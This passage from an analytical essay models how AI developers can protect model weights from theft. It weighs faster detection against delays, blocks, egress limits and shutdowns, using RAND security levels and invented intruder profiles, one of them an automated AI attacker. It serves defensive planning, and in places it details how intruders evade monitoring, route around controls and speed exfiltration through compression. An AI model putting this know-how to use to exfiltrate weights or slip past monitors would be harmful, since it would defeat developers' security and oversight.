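The share of time an intruder spends in control is a sensible measure for a power grid, because evicting the intruder restores the operator's control, and halving the intruder's time in Ready roughly halves the opportunity to do damage. Evicting a thief from a developer's servers, however, does not recover a stolen copy of the weights. For weights that already exist, the developer should therefore estimate the time until the first complete copy leaves, and the chance that this happens before the weights lose their value.

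Late detection can still help. Ready in GPLADD corresponds to having read access to the weights, and the intruder still has to copy them. With a 5 per cent chance of detection per hour, a one-hour copy succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and doubling the chance of detection lowers this only to 90 per cent. If an egress limit lengthens the copy to 48 hours, the same doubling lowers the intruder's chance of success from 8.5 to 0.6 per cent. Detection in Ready can then postpone the first theft by many attempts, but this effect would not be visible in the share of time the intruder spends there.

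That share is more useful for weights that do not exist yet. If a developer finishes training a new model at a random moment, the share is the chance that an intruder already has access to where the weights will be stored. Under the grid attack estimates, doubling detection in Ready would cut this chance from 17 to 9 per cent. But an intruder without access at that moment would gain it about four days later on average, so the lower share would help mainly if the weights were exposed there for only a few hours.

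## Faster detection compared with harder steps

A developer can lower the theft probability, P, by raising the hazard of being stopped, μ, or by making the intruder's stages longer. The product formula puts both on one scale. If stage i takes a_i days on average, its factor λ_i/(λ_i + μ) equals 1/(1 + μa_i), and taking logarithms gives

ln P = −Σ_i ln(1 + μa_i).

Raising μ by 1 per cent has the same effect as making every stage 1 per cent longer, because μ appears only in the products μa_i.

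### What each improvement is worth

A 1 per cent rise in μ lowers P by about

Σ_i μa_i/(1 + μa_i) per cent.

Each term in this sum is the chance that the defender stops the intruder during stage i, if the intruder reaches it. In the running example, with five 2-day stages and a defender who takes an average of 10 days, each term is one-sixth. A 1 per cent rise in μ therefore lowers P by 0.83 per cent, while making a single stage 1 per cent longer lowers it by 0.17 per cent.

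Larger changes follow the same pattern. Halving the defender's time lowers P from 0.40 to 0.19. Doubling the length of one stage lowers it only to 0.34, and that stage would have to grow about eightfold, to 16 days, to have the same effect as halving the defender's time. Doubling all five stages would have exactly the same effect. On these assumptions, halving the defender's time is the better investment if it costs less than doubling every stage.

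Some controls do not lengthen a stage but make it impossible for some intruders. These belong to Lohn's blockade rather than to delay. If a control at stage i stops a share b_i of the intruders who reach it, then

ln P = Σ_i ln(1 − b_i) − Σ_i ln(1 + μa_i).

Making one stage impossible in half of all attempts lowers P to 0.20, about the same reduction as halving the defender's time. It would still halve P if the defender were ten times slower.

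If a developer can lengthen only one stage of an attack, the best choice depends on the measure. One that adds a fixed number of hours, such as a compulsory review, does most good at a short stage, while one that slows the intruder's work by a fixed percentage does most good at a long stage. For example, if an attack has one stage of 1 day and another of 9 days, against the same 10-day defender, P is 0.48. Adding a day to the short stage lowers P to 0.44, while adding it to the long stage lowers P to 0.45. Making the short stage 10 per cent longer lowers P only to about 0.47, while doing the same to the long stage lowers it to 0.46.

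*Calculating the Probability of Successfully Executing the Kill Chain to Analyze Hypersonics* (Rice, 2022) studies the same choice from the attacker's side. A military force has to find, fix, track, target and engage an enemy within a fixed window, such as the flight time of a missile. The durations of the five steps are exponentially distributed, with averages from half a minute to 3 minutes. Saving a few seconds on the slowest step helps more than twice as much as saving them on the fastest when the window is 20 minutes, but less than half as much when it is 4 minutes.

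Rice calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and concludes that improving the slowest step is not always best. The same calculation applies in reverse to a developer whose defenders always take the same time. However, the result depends on comparing equal changes in seconds. Multiplying Rice's figures by the length of each step compares equal percentage changes instead, and the slowest step then matters most for every window he lists. Which step the developer should make harder therefore depends partly on whether the same effort adds a fixed number of seconds to a step or a fixed percentage of its length.

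### Detection that covers every route

The argument for spending on detection depends on the formula using the same μ throughout. A team that finds intruders faster does so at every stage and on every route, whereas hardening one route may only send the intruder to another. Suppose an intruder can gain administrator rights either by stealing a password or by exploiting a software flaw, each taking 2 days, and tries only one. If the developer makes the password eight times harder to steal, the intruder uses the flaw and P stays at 0.40. Halving the defender's time lowers P to 0.19 on both routes.

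Real networks have many more than two routes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to get closer to stealing weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It warns that extra investment against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

But monitoring has gaps too. If the developer doubles the hazard in only two of the five stages, P falls to 0.30, compared with 0.19 if it doubles the hazard in all five. Because each stage's factor depends on the product of its hazard and its length, an intruder has as much reason to avoid a closely monitored route as a slow one. BRICKSTORM's operators did something like this by hiding on appliances that cannot run ordinary security software. *Optimal Security Investments in a Prevention and Detection Game* models attackers who invest both in finding vulnerabilities and in staying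 hidden afterwards. Such attackers may offset some of the benefit of better detection by becoming stealthier.

The undetected fraction, q, sets a floor that faster detection cannot lower. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. An attack can stay secret even if the victim notices it, so this does not give a value for q, but it is a reason not to assume that q is zero. The table shows the running example if the defender would never notice one intruder in five.

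| Change | P if q is zero | P if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 52% |
| One stage takes twice as long | 34% | 48% |
| The defender takes half as long | 19% | 35% |
| One stage is impossible in half of attempts | 20% | 26% |
| The defender takes half as long and one stage is impossible in half of attempts | 9% | 17% |

The faster defender does slightly better than the block when q is zero, but the block is clearly better when q is 20 per cent, provided it stops quiet intruders as often as noisy ones.

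Faster detection also achieves little when the attack is over within hours. If each of the five stages took an hour, P would be 98 per cent against a defender who averages 10 days and 96 per cent against one who averages 5 days. Doubling the length of every stage would lower P by the same small amount. However, a block that stops half of the attempts would still halve P.

### False alarms and shutdowns

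A more sensitive detector usually raises more false alarms. Yue and Çakanyildirim (2007), in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*, optimise the detector's setting together with the choice of whether to investigate or reject its alarms, because the setting determines how many alarms the company has to deal with.

Making detection more sensitive without adding investigators can help the attacker. Suppose a developer's team receives 40 alarms a day and can investigate no more than that. A more sensitive setting would double μ from 0.1 to 0.2 per day if the team could investigate every alarm, but it produces 100 alarms a day. The team picks 40 of them at random, so μ falls to 0.08 and P rises from 0.40 to 0.48. To benefit from the new setting, the developer must also pay for more investigators.

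The developer could let software block suspicious activity without waiting for a person. *Improving Intrusion Prevention Models* explains that such systems protect immediately but have to trade off missing attacks against blocking legitimate activity. It proposes a hybrid that both detects and blocks. A mistaken block might cut off the developer's customers or interrupt a training run.

Whether to shut systems down after an alarm depends on how often alarms are real. Suppose losing the weights would cost 1 billion dollars and a shutdown costs 3 million. For an intruder in the first stage of the running example, a shutdown lowers the chance of theft from 40 to 10 per cent. Some risk remains because the intruder may have a hidden way back in. A shutdown therefore saves an average of 300 million dollars when the alarm is real, so it is worthwhile if at least one alarm in 100 is real. With one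 alarm a day and two real intrusions a year, only about one alarm in 180 is real. Shutting down every time would cost 1.1 billion dollars a year to prevent 600 million in losses.

The answer changes if the same alarms come from the last stage, where the intruder has an 83 per cent chance of success. Shutting down in response to a real alarm then saves 733 million dollars, and shutdowns are justified if at least one alarm in 244 is real. A developer might therefore automate the response where data leave the network and have people check alarms from earlier stages. Blocking only the suspicious transfer would cost less than a full shutdown, which strengthens the case for automation there.

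### Controls that block and controls that buy time

Some measures that make an attacker's steps harder have the advantage of working even if nobody is watching. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six controls for protecting model weights. They encrypt the weights, restrict who can reach them and keep them on secure servers instead of local devices. All six are meant to block a thief, so their value does not depend on how quickly the defender responds.

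The objection that intruders will take another route is also weaker near the weights. There may be dozens of ways into a developer's network, but a thief who copies the weights over the network has to reach a system that stores them and then get them out. Making those two steps harder affects every such route. The developer has to know where all the copies are, because a thief could otherwise take a forgotten one from a researcher's server. This is why RAND treats keeping the copies on a small number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls.

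Delay at the exit also gives defenders more time to respond to earlier alarms. RAND recommends a similar delay of at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to code that controls access to the weights, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

Most of the benefit comes from reviewers reading the proposed change. In the running example, a fixed delay of one day would lower P from 0.40 to 0.36 if detection were no more likely on that day than on any other. If reviewers also had an even chance of recognising the malicious change and expelling the intruder, P would fall to 0.18. An intruder who does not need to change that code avoids both the delay and the review.

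Blocks fail against people with unexpected access. An insider may already be past most of them, and an outsider may know of a "zero-day", a software flaw that the vendor has not yet discovered. RAND expects capable attackers to have several zero-days at any time. A control that stops half of all intruders might therefore stop nearly every criminal but almost no intelligence services. Using the average b_i for an attack by an intelligence service would then make the developer look much safer than it is.

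Some routes on RAND's list, such as stealing hardware or picking up signals that leak from it, also avoid the network exit. Neither an egress limit nor a check on outgoing traffic would delay someone who steals a disk.

Strict controls also slow legitimate work. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some thought the number of people with access to the weights must fall to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or infeasible. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some called very useful and easy to reconcile with normal work and others called ineffective and very harmful to it.

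Limits on outgoing data also do little to protect a developer's research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a valuable technique can leak in a short conversation, whereas weights are large files that a developer can keep in a few places. It concludes that protecting techniques requires dividing them among small groups of staff, and that the strictest protection would restrict travel and might require living quarters on site. A developer worried about both kinds of theft therefore cannot spend its whole security budget on limiting outgoing data.

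### RAND's attacker tiers and security levels

RAND developed five security levels in consultation with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level describes the protection a developer would probably need against one of five tiers of attacker, and includes the measures of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the tier definitions, which give roughly how many people and how much time and money an attacker has for a single operation.

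| Level | Attacker it should withstand | What it adds to monitoring | What it adds to isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | A log of who accessed the weights | Access limited to relevant staff |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Logs of all sensitive activity, checks for stray copies | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
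| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; also insiders | Automatic detection of unusual activity, manual spot checks, decoys | A few central storage sites, no direct read access even for authorised staff |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources | Logs that nobody can edit, an alert for any unfamiliar traffic | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on output |
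| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state resources | Supervision of everyone with access, rigorous device inspections | No outside network connection, except for production use |

The times in the table include preparation before the intruder enters the network, so they are not attack times, T_A. They are more useful as a guide to how long an attacker can keep going. If a delay makes copying the weights take longer than that, it prevents the theft.

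At level 4, for example, RAND suggests that the hardware should let out no more data per year than, say, 5 per cent of the size of the weights, though it says that setting the right figure needs more research. At that rate, an uncompressed copy would take 20 years to extract. With the 14-fold compression that Brown and colleagues achieved on a small model, it would take 17 months, which is longer than the year available to the level 4 attacker. With 32-fold compression, it would take seven and a half months.

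An intruder would also risk discovery throughout the copying. If the risk of discovery is the same each day and matches Mandiant's 122-day median for espionage, the chance of finishing is about 5 per cent for the 17-month copy and 27 per cent for the shorter one. These figures leave out intruders who would never be noticed, but they show that even slow detection is valuable when a strict limit prolongs the copying.

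At level 3, RAND suggests several ways for developers to let researchers use the weights without being able to read them directly. One is to let them run any code on a server that restricts its output. RAND's example is a limit of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with up to 50 accounts. If a 1-terabyte model compresses to 72 gigabytes, one dishonest researcher would need six years to copy the weights, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need about six weeks. RAND also suggests limiting total output to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. The theft would then take at least seven years however many accounts the intruder controlled, so the total limit matters more than the individual quotas.

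Another requirement is independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND recommends two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If each layer independently stopped half of all intruders, 25 per cent would get through at level 3, 6 per cent at level 4 and 0.4 per cent at level 5. But if one intruder in ten had an accomplice who could open every layer, at least 10 per cent would get through, however many layers there were.

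RAND is much less specific about speed. Its full benchmarks set deadlines for installing software updates, including two days for critical updates to employees' devices at level 3. The summary of measures includes rapid incident response and staff who are always available, but sets no target for detection or containment time. Two developers could therefore meet the same level and have very different values of P.

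AI developers' published plans are hard to compare with these levels. If the unverified Financial Times rating is right, OpenAI and Anthropic are at least one level short of withstanding most state operations. Anthropic's bandwidth limits and prototype isolated environments resemble measures from levels 4 and 5, but the security standard behind the limits does not cover the targeted state attacks that those levels are meant to withstand.

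RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic's more recent doubts about isolated networks are consistent with that judgment. Until level 5 is achievable, a developer facing the most capable states has to rely on partial isolation and on detection that may miss their attacks.

### Four kinds of intruder

The better investment depends on who is attacking. The next table gives invented times for four intruders. Each attack takes a fixed time, detection has a constant hazard δ during the intrusion, and containment takes a fixed time R.

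| Intruder | Attack time | Average time to detect, if ever noticed | Time to contain | Never noticed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast criminal | 12 hours | 5 days | 6 hours | 0% |
| Patient spy | 60 days | 100 days | 3 days | 20% |
| Insider with read access | 2 days | 200 days | 1 day | 30% |
| Automated AI attacker | 2 hours | 5 days | 6 hours | 0% |

The theft probability is

P = q + (1 − q) × e^(−δ(T_A − R)),

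or 1 if the attack takes no longer than containment. The developer can halve the average time to detect, impose an egress limit that adds 5 days to the copy, or do both. The last column gives the share of attempts that a block would have to stop to match the better of the two single investments.

| Intruder | No change | Detection twice as fast | 5 more days of copying | Both | Block needed to match |
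|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast criminal | 95% | 90% | 35% | 12% | 63% |
| Patient spy | 65% | 46% | 63% | 43% | 30% |
| Insider with read access | 99.7% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 2% |
| Automated AI attacker | 100% | 100% | 38% | 14% | 62% |

Against the fast criminal, the extra copying time helps far more than faster detection. Without it, faster detection does almost nothing, because the original attack has only 6 hours in which detection would leave enough time for containment. Once the copy takes 5 days longer, the same improvement in detection lowers P from 35 to 12 per cent. A criminal may also give up and look for an easier target, which a spy with orders to steal one particular model is less likely to do.

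Against the patient spy, faster detection works much better than adding only 5 days to a 60-day operation. The egress limit would have to add 57 days to have the same effect. Searching old logs and inspecting machines for hidden intruders seem the most useful forms of detection, since real-time alerts have already failed to catch the spy early. But P cannot fall below 20 per cent without a block or a delay so long that the spy gives up. Isolation would be better than faster detection if it stopped more than 30 per cent of such spies, which is uncertain because a state intelligence service may have several ways round it.

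The insider is almost certain to succeed whether the developer speeds up detection or slows the copy, because reading and copying the files looks like ordinary work. A block needs to stop only 2 per cent of insiders to do better than the 5-day delay. The obvious block is to remove direct read access. If the insider could then copy only RAND's 1 gigabyte a month, the theft would take years instead of days. RAND also requires several people to approve sensitive changes, so that one dishonest employee can't remove the restriction alone.

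The automated AI attacker finishes in a third of the time people need to contain it, so faster detection alone achieves nothing. The egress limit gives people enough time to act. Automatic containment would not be a substitute for the limit. Even if containment were instant, P would still be 98 per cent, because most attacks would go unnoticed for more than 2 hours.

Software can also launch many attacks at once. If an AI attacker made 20 independent attempts, each with a 38 per cent chance, at least one theft would be almost certain. Keeping the overall chance to 10 per cent would require a P of about 0.5 per cent for each attempt. With the 5-day delay in place, the defender would then have to notice intruders within 22 hours on average instead of 5 days. This may be too pessimistic, because 20 similar attacks leave more traces than one, and a defender who recognised one attack could look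 for the rest. But all 20 could exploit the same flaw, in which case a block that failed against one attack would also fail against the others.

### Dividing a budget

Because μ and the stage lengths multiply, a developer will often do best to spend on both. Suppose the whole budget could make either the defender three times as fast or every stage three times as long. Either choice would bring P in the running example down to 9.5 per cent. If half the budget could double either one, splitting the budget between them would bring P down to 5.3 per cent. In general, the developer should shift money towards detection until raising μ by a further 1 per cent costs as much as making every stage 1 per cent longer.

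Published models of this trade-off usually have a different aim. In *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests*, a defender divides resources between preventing attacks on a set of computers and speeding up the recovery of those the attacker takes over. The attacker chooses where to attack, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own plan. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (2025) adds detectors that can be wrong about which computers the attacker has taken over. Its defender tries to avoid the losses from computers staying under the attacker's control for a long time.

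Quick recovery always has some value in these models, but it cannot bring back copied weights, so a developer who used such a model unchanged would spend too much on recovery.

Soikkeli and colleagues study spare servers that keep a website running during an attack, and find that these can cut the expected cost of an attack by up to about half. But the owner pays for the servers all the time, so whether they are worth having depends on how often attacks occur. The same is true of controls on weights. If a control costs 20 million dollars a year and lowers P from 0.40 to 0.20, and a theft would cost 1 billion, the control saves 200 million per attempt on average. It pays for itself if a serious attempt occurs at least once every ten years.

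Developers have not published the cost curves needed to do this calculation with real numbers. These curves would show how much μ rises with each additional million dollars spent on monitoring, and how much the stages lengthen or the share of blocked intruders grows with each additional million spent on hardening. RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates of both the benefits and the costs of the strictest measures. A developer could start to build its own curves by having the same red team attack before and after each improvement, and recording the money spent and the working time lost.
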